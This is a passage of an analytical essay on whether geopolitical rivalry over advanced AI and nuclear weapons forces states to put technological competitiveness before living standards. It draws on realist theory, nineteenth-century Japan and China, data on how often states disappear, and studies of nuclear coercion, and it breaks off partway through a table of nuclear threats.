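# Whether geopolitical competition over advanced AI and nuclear weapons forces states to prioritise technological competitiveness

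## The argument in five steps

A common argument in security policy debates is that geopolitical competition leaves governments little say over their priorities. States with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons can coerce states without them. A government that wants to keep deciding its own affairs must therefore put technological competitiveness first, even if its people live worse as a result. This means matching or surpassing its rivals in the technologies that decide military and economic power.

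The best-known short version comes from the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who said of AI in September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, cited the remark alongside others from those years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wanted a national AI strategy like the one the United States had for space during the Cold War. Elon Musk warned that unchecked growth in AI could set off a third world war. Horowitz was more guarded and thought that how armies and governments use a technology usually matters more than who has it first. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a platform for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies changed naval war by using it as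 a mobile airfield.

In *National Power After AI*, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected AI to change what national power consists of, rather than just make existing forces ten per cent faster or stronger. They compared it to the Industrial Revolution, which made industrial capacity and access to certain resources central to national power. On that view, a state that falls behind risks having a weaker army, and its existing strengths may also stop mattering.

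Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. No authority above states protects them.
2. States with advanced AI and nuclear weapons can threaten states without them.
3. States without them therefore lose strategic autonomy, which is the ability to decide their own vital policies without another state's permission or threats settling the matter.
4. So each state must acquire the technologies, and its rivals answer in kind.
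5. So technological competitiveness outranks living standards.

The argument starts from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. When Putin suspended Russia's part in a nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, no court or police force could make Moscow readmit the inspectors. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and issued a joint "peace declaration", but Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, said of the declaration's pushback against international courts: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Theorists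 disagree about why anarchy should compel states to compete.

The claim that rivals answer in kind rests on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond. China's nuclear forces are an example. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China, which used to store its warheads apart from its missiles, may now keep up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. This appears to be a defensive step, meant to strengthen China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack (its second-strike capability). Yet advocates of a larger American arsenal are using the deployments to argue for loading more warheads onto American launchers, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute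 (SIPRI). SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the great powers' efforts to protect themselves deepen everyone's insecurity.

Each step in the argument needs a premise that the short version leaves out. A threat takes away a government's autonomy only if the government believes it and has no good way to counter it. A state that loses autonomy has to build the technology itself only if it cannot rely on another state's protection, such as a nuclear umbrella (a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally that has no nuclear weapons). Competitiveness can take priority over living standards only where the two conflict. They clearly conflict when a government buys missiles with money it could have spent on hospitals, but less clearly when the technology also makes the country richer.

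### What "forces" could mean

To say that competition forces states to put technology first could mean any of three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

- **Survival:** no state that refuses to compete survives. Others conquer it, or it keeps its flag and loses control of its policies.
- **Prohibitive cost:** a state could refuse and survive, but at a cost higher than any government would accept.
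- **Price:** refusal merely costs something, and a government can weigh that cost against pensions or schools as it weighs any other.

A single state that refused to compete and kept its autonomy would refute the survival reading as a universal law, though a defender could reply that sufficiently powerful AI has not existed long enough to do its damage. The prohibitive-cost reading concerns what governments will tolerate, so the most relevant cases are governments that had the means to compete, knew roughly what they would lose by abstaining, and still abstained. Hardly anyone would deny the price reading, but it supports very little. If the other readings fail, states are under pressure to compete but are not forced to, and nothing follows about what must outrank living standards.

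Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay on pacing AI development that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects pull ahead. This is a claim about the consequences of slowing down, and it is easily mistaken for the claim that states are forced to compete. The second claim follows only if falling behind is also intolerable, and that premise needs its own defence.

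Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how far ahead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that American policy implies a larger lead is always better, and concludes that the fear of China is "less of a capability problem than a psychological one". If that is right, some of the compulsion to compete comes from what governments believe about their rivals. Mistaken beliefs can influence policy as much as true ones, but better information can weaken them, though it doesn't help against a real threat of conquest.

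Which reading the evidence supports, and for which states, is the question to put to each link of the chain.

### The position in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States own around 83 per cent of those usable warheads. China has about 620 and is adding to its arsenal faster than any other state. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, held each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that this left both sides without caps for the first time in more than half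 a century. President Trump wants any successor treaty to include China, which refuses to take part. The Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and the three leaders announced no arms-control talks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, comes from a handful of American firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

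### How a bomb differs from a general-purpose technology

The argument treats AI and nuclear weapons as a pair, with some reason. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues in the group's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments can no longer deal with the two dangers separately, because the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. Bracken, in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), also expects AI to spill over into nuclear forces and strategy. So far the overlap looks modest. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI in nuclear command is used mainly for support tasks such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, not for targeting or launch decisions, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

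As technologies, however, AI and nuclear weapons have little in common. A nuclear weapon has one use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that changes most of the economy; Horowitz compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Besides being general-purpose, AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about its risks, and its development is fast and uncertain. At least three of these differences matter for the five steps.

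Warheads can be counted. Analysts estimate arsenals from the missiles and bombers a state fields and from the plutonium and enriched uranium it has produced, and New START gave both sides an agreed number to inspect against. AI has no such unit, and the measures of China's distance from the United States in 2026 show the trouble this causes:

- In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put China's best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
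- Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world that same month. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported.
- In October the analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called the American lead the narrowest on record. On a test called LiveBench the best score from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, a gap of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure is in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), along with the less flattering one that only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.
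- In late November a different index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model at 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months.

Some of this disagreement comes from what each test covers. The November index had recently changed its method in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores. Tom's Hardware also presented a gap of six to seven months as general, though Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, had measured only cybersecurity skill. A difference of 3 per cent on one test cannot be converted into months. Nearly all the estimates given in months fall between four and nine, so "some months behind" is about as precise as the evidence allows. This is awkward for the argument, because a government told to keep level with its rivals cannot be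 sure whether it is level.

AI, unlike a bomb, also has civilian uses. Horowitz gives the example of image recognition, where the same kind of software that tags holiday photographs also sorts drone video for the American military in Project Maven. Spending on AI may therefore bring cheaper services or better medicine, which spending on warheads does not, so the sacrifice in the fifth step is much less certain for AI than for nuclear arms. These civilian uses also explain why scholars are cautious about calling the AI contest an arms race, in which rivals keep expanding or improving their forces because the other does. According to Hatz, scholars tend to reject that label for AI competition as a whole and call it a "technology race", but accept that it could include an arms race in military uses.

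The most striking difference is that AI spreads faster than nuclear weapons. Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine states have the bomb. Chinese laboratories have been matching American models within months, and once they publish a model's weights, any government with enough computers can run it. Bracken holds that no advantage in this kind of competition lasts very long, because others copy it or come up with something better. A state that maintains its warheads can rely on them for decades, but staying at the AI frontier requires a competitive new model in every generation, as Kimi K3's two months in the top places suggest.

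AI may not always spread this easily. Horowitz allowed that computing costs could shut out all but the richest companies and countries, or that the most important military uses could come from closed defence research that rivals find hard to imitate. Being early would then bring a much larger advantage. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one task, and today's models are far more general. The chips that train them are physical objects that governments can track and withhold, and several proposals in Hatz's review would control them much as states control the material for nuclear bombs. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is still a forecast, but many of the strongest versions of the argument depend on it, since a state that had it alone might not leave its rivals time to copy anything.

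### Which states have what

Sorting states by the two technologies gives four groups.

| | With frontier AI | Without frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **With nuclear weapons** | United States; China, some months behind | Russia, North Korea, Pakistan; also the United Kingdom, France, India and Israel |
| **Without nuclear weapons** | Nearly empty | Japan, Germany, Brazil and most other states |

China's place depends on how strictly "frontier" is defined. If only the very best models count, the United States is the only country in its category. Britain is also a borderline case, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both countries. France has its own laboratory, Mistral, but it is not near the frontier. Mistral's Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3,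 released a few weeks earlier, scored about 147.

No state without nuclear weapons clearly produces frontier AI models, though such states can pay for access to American models or download Chinese ones. Russia, Pakistan and North Korea show what nuclear weapons do for a state without leading AI, but there is no example of the reverse. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether leading AI alone would protect a state or frighten its neighbours.

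The box with the most states is also the most mixed. Japan and Germany are rich and protected by the American nuclear umbrella, while Brazil has no such promise from anyone. SIPRI notes that in 2025 Germany was among several European states that showed interest in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. Such arrangements would let Germany rely on more allies for deterrence without building its own weapons. Governments would also have to do very different things to follow the five steps. The United States would only have to keep its nuclear weapons and its place at the AI frontier. Russia has some 4,400 usable warheads but, nine years after Putin's remark about ruling the world, is not at the AI frontier. Brazil, if it took the argument literally, would need both a bomb and a leading AI laboratory, and it would start well behind on each.

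## Why competition might leave states no choice

Anarchy alone does not compel a government to build anything. Brazil has lived under anarchy since independence in 1822 and has neither nuclear weapons nor a leading AI laboratory. For anarchy to force states to compete, some process must either remove those that do not or make them change course. Theorists described several such processes long before AI became a concern, and their accounts leave governments very different amounts of choice.

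### Selection and imitation

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the usual starting point, assumes only that states live in anarchy and that their main aim is to survive. According to Mearsheimer's summary in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), it follows that states will care about their place in the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals. Selection and imitation keep states under pressure to do so.

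Waltz explained selection by comparing states to firms in a market, where it happens without anyone having to plan or understand it. A firm that ignores its costs goes bankrupt, so after a while most of the surviving firms are ones that kept their costs down, by good judgement or by luck. Likewise, states that neglect their strength lose wars, territory or standing, and the states that still matter a century later are mostly ones that maintained it.

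Imitation means that governments copy what worked for others. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, Japan and the major powers of continental Europe copied its system of professional military staffs. Imitation is much quicker than selection, because a government can learn from a neighbour's defeat without suffering its own. But it ultimately depends on selection, because states would have little reason to copy the leaders if those that fell behind came to no harm.

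Waltz did not assume that governments are rational. Many great powers have behaved foolishly, often because an interest group or a headstrong leader got its way at home. Waltz claimed that such states usually suffer for it. Mearsheimer thinks that leaving out the assumption of rationality greatly weakens the theory, because it can then no longer predict what any particular state will do. He concludes that the theory's main value is normative, in describing how states ought to act. If so, the fourth step of the argument, that each state must acquire the technologies, is advice that a state can reject, and its force depends on how much the state would suffer for doing so.

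Waltz's advice is also milder than the five steps suggest. A threatened state can build up its own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or find allies, which is external balancing. It should not try to dominate, because the other powers will combine against it, or as Waltz put it, "Success leads to failure". A government that followed Waltz would try not to fall behind and be wary of getting too far ahead.

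### Uncertainty about intentions

John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, thinks the pressure is much stronger than that. In an interview published in *Conversations in International Relations*, he argued that states compete for security because they live in anarchy, want to survive and can never be sure of their neighbours' intentions. The first two conditions are not enough, he said, because anarchy would be harmless if every government knew that its neighbours only wanted to be left alone.

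The Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, an account of a discussion of Mearsheimer's 2001 book, sets out the five assumptions behind the full theory. States live in anarchy, all of them have some ability to attack, none can be certain of another's long-term intentions, survival is their highest goal, and they calculate rationally. Together, these mean that a government has to plan for what its neighbours could do. A coup or an election could turn a friendly neighbour hostile, and it would still have the same missiles. Nor can anyone say how strong a rival will be in twenty years, so no margin of superiority is certain to be enough. The safest course for a state is to become by far the strongest in its region and to stop any other state from doing the same elsewhere. Mearsheimer therefore expects China to try to push the United States out of Asia, much as the United States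 once pushed the European powers out of the Americas.

Qian gave a psychological explanation for Washington's inability to say how big a lead over China would be enough. On Mearsheimer's assumptions, one would expect the same inability from people who are thinking clearly. Mearsheimer (2026) used the phrase "iron cage" in the title of an article on anarchy, and it suits a world in which even a peaceful government has to act like an ambitious one.

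The weak point in this argument is the step from "cannot be certain" to "must assume the worst". Britain has enough warheads to destroy the largest American cities, yet no American government arms itself against Britain. Governments act on how likely an attack seems, and they are fairly good at distinguishing a state like Britain from one like the Soviet Union. If so, uncertainty drives some pairs of states to compete, but not most.

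The record of states that sought all the power they could get isn't encouraging either. Mearsheimer lists Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany as cases that contradict Waltz, who thinks a sensible state would not seek that much power. But all four were decisively defeated, which rather supports Waltz's advice. Mearsheimer can answer that rational states sometimes lose reasonable gambles because they have to guess at their enemies' strength and resolve, and that the United States came to dominate its own hemisphere. However, that is a single success, on a continent with no other great power, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

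### Competition as a filter

The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied reasoning similar to Waltz's and Mearsheimer's about states to technologies and institutions. He called the mechanism "military-economic adaptationism" in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society and leaves people little say. Inventors, generals and ministers may choose freely and for many reasons, but some choices make a society richer or stronger than its rivals, which then have to copy those choices or lose ground. Over time, the technologies and institutions that survive this military and economic competition are mostly ones that helped societies compete.

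Competition can eliminate a state's institutions without eliminating the state. A country can keep its name, flag and even its emperor while replacing its army, tax system and schools. This makes Dafoe's version of the argument harder to refute than Waltz's, because counting the states that have disappeared would miss most of the effect.

The argument also depends on several conditions, and Dafoe considers the scale of analysis the most important. Personal choices and politics explain most of what happens in a single laboratory over five years, but the same history can look almost inevitable when viewed across all states over a century. There must also be real military or economic competition, because a society that no rival can reach may keep a weaker technology indefinitely. The technology has to make a large difference, and rivals have to be able to use their advantage before the laggard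 catches up. Barry Posen, another realist, reached a related conclusion about military policy. In Mearsheimer's summary, states follow strategic logic when they face a serious threat and fall back on the bad habits of their military organisations when they don't.

People who cite this kind of theory in policy debates tend to forget the condition about scale. A finance minister cannot work out what next year's budget must include from a claim about which institutions survive for a hundred years.

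### Japan and China face industrial navies

The closest thing to a test of whether competition leaves states no choice comes from the nineteenth century. Within about a decade of each other, China and Japan faced Western warships they could not defeat, and their governments responded differently.

For China the threat arrived with the First Opium War of 1839–42. British steamships went up rivers, and Chinese sailing junks could not stop them. In treaties imposed in 1842 and 1843, Britain took Hong Kong, opened five ports, limited China's import duties, and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts. Britain did not conquer the country as a whole, and the Qing dynasty stayed on the throne, but it lost control of its own tariffs. This is the loss of autonomy described in the third step.

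Japan had been at peace and largely closed to the outside world for two centuries, so it had little reason to keep up with European gunnery. That changed in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Edo Bay with four warships. By 1858 Japan had signed treaties much like China's. In 1863 and 1864 Western ships bombarded the domains of Satsuma and Choshu, which had tried to resist. Men from those two domains led the overthrow of the shogun's government in 1868.

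The new Meiji government took the fourth step quickly. It abolished the feudal domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's stipends in 1876. It hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and opened an engineering college in Tokyo under a Scottish principal, Henry Dyer. From the 1860s Chinese officials also built modern arsenals and a dockyard, and they later bought two German battleships more powerful than anything in the Japanese fleet. But they added the new weapons while keeping the old structure of the state. China had several regional fleets under different commanders, and when war with Japan came in 1894 the southern ones mostly stayed out of it. At the Battle of the Yalu River in September, China lost five ships and Japan lost none. Under the peace treaty, China had to cede Taiwan and pay an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver. Japan regained legal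 jurisdiction over foreigners on its soil in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911.

So far this case supports the mechanism well. Both states faced a severe penalty, and the one that adapted recovered its autonomy. But for much of this time China's government was also fighting the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed about 20 million people or more. A severe penalty gives a state a reason to adapt, but not the means. Siam (now Thailand) also kept its independence without building a significant industrial navy, by playing Britain and France off against each other and ceding substantial territory to both.

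The third detail concerns living standards. Meiji Japan paid for its reforms mostly with a land tax, set in 1873 at 3 per cent of the land's assessed value and due in cash however bad the harvest. Peasants rose against it in 1876, and the government cut the rate to 2.5 per cent the next year. Even a government that felt its country's independence was at stake could bargain over the burden on ordinary people. Japan's success also did not make it safe for good. It annexed Korea in 1910, tried to dominate Asia, and came under American occupation in 1945.

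### How often states die

Selection works only if some states disappear, or at least suffer badly, and if those that fail to compete suffer most. Waltz knew that the death rate among states was low. In *Theory of International Politics*, he asked whether states or companies were more likely to be around in a hundred years, listing the Soviet Union among the states and Ford among the companies. The Soviet Union fell apart twelve years after the book was published, although nobody had conquered it and it had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world.

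Conquest was once common. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has calculated that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared about every three years on average, when there were far fewer states than now. Japan took Korea, Italy took Ethiopia in 1936, Germany absorbed Austria in 1938 and the Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940. Conquest has been rare since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

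The selection story is just as poor at explaining which states died. Fazal's *State Death* finds that this depended largely on geography. The most vulnerable were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and so has a reason to take it first. Poland is the classic example. Its neighbours divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century and again in 1939. A better army might have helped, but Poland's main problem was its location. Being advanced did not guarantee survival either. France was one of the leading industrial powers in 1940, and Germany defeated it in six weeks.

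Fazal attributes the survival of states after 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. It may also be because nuclear weapons arrived in the same year, or because occupying a modern country costs more than it brings in. Whichever explanation is right, the survival reading of "forces" is wrong for most states in most of the past eighty years, because dozens of them have survived despite being militarily weak and technologically backward.

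A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that if the norm against conquest rests on American power, weak states survive because a strong one kept competing, and selection among states is only suspended. Fazal warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. Russia's declared annexation of four Ukrainian regions in 2022 is the sort of event that would weaken the norm. This gives the United States a reason to stay strong and Kuwait a reason to care about the United States, but it doesn't give Kuwait a reason to build its own AI laboratory.

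### What a state has to do to compete

Even if the pressure is real, a state under pressure may not need to own the leading technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory, which argues that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. The theory fits the Battle of the Yalu well, because China bought German battleships but did not reorganise the navy that sailed them.

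The theory also explains why responses to a new weapon differ so much. In the dissertation that led to the book, Horowitz named several options besides adoption, including trying to counter the innovation, allying with a state that has it, and moving towards neutrality. The choice depends on what adoption would cost and how much upheaval it would bring. Poor states facing an expensive weapon will tend to seek allies. For the five-step argument, this means the same threat can lead Japan to build, Siam to bargain and another state to rely on an ally, and all three responses may be sensible.

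Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, questions whether a state has to be first. The standard account of how great powers rise, leading-sector theory, holds that the first country to get hold of a disruptive new industry will pull ahead of the rest (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). To find lessons for AI, Ding studied the two industrial revolutions and the contest between the United States and Japan in information technology. He said on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a think-tank in Brussels, that all the evidence pointed to something very different from the standard account.

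Ding argues that countries gained economic leadership by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States became the leading economy because its firms used machine tools in one industry after another and its colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan held a commanding position in consumer electronics and important kinds of semiconductor, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States trained more people in computing, used computers in more parts of its economy, and stayed ahead.

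There are only three cases, and the United States is the winner in two of them. It also had a huge home market and a fast-growing population, which would have helped it under any theory. Still, the cases seriously weaken the claim that a country becomes a great power by inventing the key technology first, because if that were true, Germany and Japan should have won.

The military side may work similarly. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that the deepest military effects of technological change come from general-purpose technologies, though most theories of military innovation focus on narrow ones such as the aircraft carrier. On their account, these effects are broad and slow to arrive. They favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, since adopting a technology like electricity requires skilled workers such as electricians.

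If Ding is right, competitiveness depends less on owning the best AI model than on having engineers, schools, and firms that can make good use of a capable one. Wellisz argues that states should therefore train a large pool of engineers and invest in spreading AI, since no single country can monopolise a technology of this kind. Most states could do a fair amount of this, and voters would like much of it even without the competition. Meiji Japan supports Ding's view, since it invented almost none of the technology that saved it.

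This helps only up to a point. A state can only spread a technology it can get, and the great powers Ding studied were mostly free to buy or copy one another's machines. Diffusion also takes decades, which is too slow for a government that expects a threat in five years. And if a lead in AI compounded, with each generation of models helping to build the next, being first could matter far more than it did for machine tools.

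### Compulsion without conquest

Losing influence, or having to accept another state's terms on trade and borders, may be enough to make a government change its policy. Defenders of the argument therefore need not claim that falling behind destroys a state. The Qing dynasty lasted seventy years after losing the First Opium War, but few governments would want the same experience.

There is some evidence that competition pushes states to adopt new technologies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied how quickly countries took up new technologies over roughly two hundred years. They argue that states do so partly to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. In their data, adoption speeds up when power is spread more evenly among the leading states, which is when leaders have more rivals to worry about. The finding supports the idea that competition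 changes what governments do at home, even if no state is conquered. But adopting sooner under pressure does not show that any of these countries had no alternative.

A state can lose influence without losing its strategic autonomy. Almost every state has less influence than the United States, and most still run their own schools, courts and foreign policies. In the mid-1980s New Zealand turned away American warships that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. Washington suspended its promise to defend the country, a serious loss for a small state far from its allies, but New Zealand kept the ban. China in the 1840s, by contrast, had lost its strategic autonomy and could not even set its own customs duties. The argument holds only if states without advanced AI and nuclear weapons end up like China. The history of industrial navies shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

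## What nuclear weapons protect, and how states manage without them

Before 1945 an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could attack the enemy's cities at will. American bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, but only after the United States had spent three years destroying the fleet and air force that stood in the way. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's capital within an hour, even if it has lost every battle.

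The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in the 1960s. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon applies it to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon thinks people often misunderstand what was revolutionary about nuclear weapons. In his view, the size of the explosion matters mainly because the weaker side can now inflict that much damage.

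### From a wrestling match to an auction

Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful wrestler usually wins, even if he cares less about winning. He compares a conflict between two nuclear states to an auction in which the states bid by taking risks and the highest bidder wins. A government can put its bombers on alert, move missiles to the front, or continue a conventional fight that might escalate. Each step makes nuclear war a little more likely, so the side that cares less should back down first.

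As a rough rule, a government should stay in a crisis only while the chance of nuclear war is below V/L, where V is the value it places on what is in dispute and L is what it would lose in a nuclear war. If toppling Kim Jong Un is worth a hundredth as much to Washington as its own cities, Washington should give up once the risk passes 1 per cent. For Kim, losing power is about as bad as a nuclear war, so almost any risk of war is worth running to keep it. In practice neither side knows the other's V, which is why crises happen and why they are dangerous.

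North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny next to any of theirs. Before 1945 such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now, provided that some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, invading it is far too risky, even for the United States, which has thousands more warheads.

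Economic size therefore matters less for defence than it used to. In a conventional war, a large economy pays for more tanks and aircraft, and the side with more of them tends to win. But extra tanks are of little use for conquering a state that can reliably destroy a few of its attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that even a country made enormously rich by AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If that is right, and if AI cannot disarm the rival first, the nine nuclear states have less need than other states to keep up with technology in order to survive.

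North Korea is weaker evidence than it seems that a regime needs nuclear weapons to survive. It tested its first bomb in 2006, after surviving for 53 years since the Korean War with a Chinese alliance and a lot of artillery within range of Seoul. Fearon also notes how exposed Seoul is to conventional attack. The bomb did make Kim's regime safer and less dependent on Beijing.

Nuclear weapons also do not protect everything a state holds. States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed ones: Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. All of them targeted land that the nuclear state was unlikely to start a nuclear war over, as one would expect if the outcome depends on how much each side cares.

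### Threats that try to change something

Deterrence means threatening an opponent so that it leaves things as they are. Schelling used the word compellence for threats meant to make an opponent do something, such as hand over a province or release prisoners. The second step of the argument, that states with advanced AI and nuclear weapons can threaten states without them, is mostly a claim about compellence, because a state that can only deter others does not take away their autonomy.

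The auction suggests that compelling should be harder than deterring, because people usually care more about keeping what they have than their neighbours care about taking it. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) give further reasons in *Standoffs*. A nuclear weapon cannot capture a town or free a hostage, and it may destroy the thing in dispute. Using one would bring sanctions and new enemies, and would encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. Since the challenger's survival is rarely at stake, the target has good reason to doubt that the challenger would accept these consequences.

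They tested this on 210 demands for change that states backed with a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. Counting every pair of challenger and target separately gives 242 cases, and in 49 of them the challenger had nuclear weapons. A threat counted as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the others 32 per cent. The rate was 16 per cent where only the challenger had nuclear weapons, which is the danger described in the five-step argument.

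The difference was no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and each pair's history of conflict, so it is not evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The result was the same when they counted warheads, or when they relaxed the definition of success to allow some fighting and partial compliance. Nuclear challengers made a show of force about as often as others, at 78 per cent against 74, so their arsenals do not seem to have led them to push harder.

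Nuclear-armed states have sometimes failed to coerce states without nuclear weapons. China could not make Vietnam leave Cambodia in 1979. North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968 and held its crew for eleven months despite American threats, even though releasing them would have been a small concession.

### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found that nuclear weapons do help in crises. *Winning with the bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons in international crises from 1945 to 2000. The advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had them. Matthew Kroenig found that, in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

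Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, took his crises from the International Crisis Behavior database. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 per cent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo in American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for American coercion, even though Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and a coalition had to drive it out.

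Kroenig's result is also fragile because the advantage appears only after statistical adjustment. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that in the raw data the side with more warheads and the side with fewer won at similar rates. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that having forces that could survive an attack mattered most. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. Four of the 20 crises come from South Asia, and South Asian Voices suggests that the link between more warheads and victory looks weaker there when the crises between India and Pakistan since 2001 are included.

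The sceptics' numbers have a problem too, because a success rate depends on how much states ask for. A critic on Duck of Minerva imagines a strong state that demands 90 per cent of what is in dispute and gets it half the time, and a weak state that demands 30 per cent and also gets it half the time. Their success rates are identical, but on average the strong state gets 45 per cent and the weak one 15. If nuclear states ask for more because they have nuclear weapons, comparing success rates will hide their advantage.

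Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states choose disputes that are harder to win. Only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. This comparison addresses a simpler version of the objection, but it doesn't measure how much of a territory each challenger demanded. Beardsley argued in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that ambitious or endangered states are the ones that build nuclear weapons. Their record in crises might have been unusual even without the bomb.

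*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises differ in kind, which helps explain why the results change with the method and the choice of cases.

In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (since published as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*), Downes and Glaser (2024) think both camps have been wrong to count threats by nuclear states in general, because most of these are not nuclear threats. Nobody in Washington suggested using a nuclear weapon against Serbia in 1999, for instance. Downes and Glaser found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons if the demand was not met.

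| Who threatened whom | Year | Demand | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1945 | Surrender | Yes |
| Soviet Union, Britain and France | 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal region | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No |
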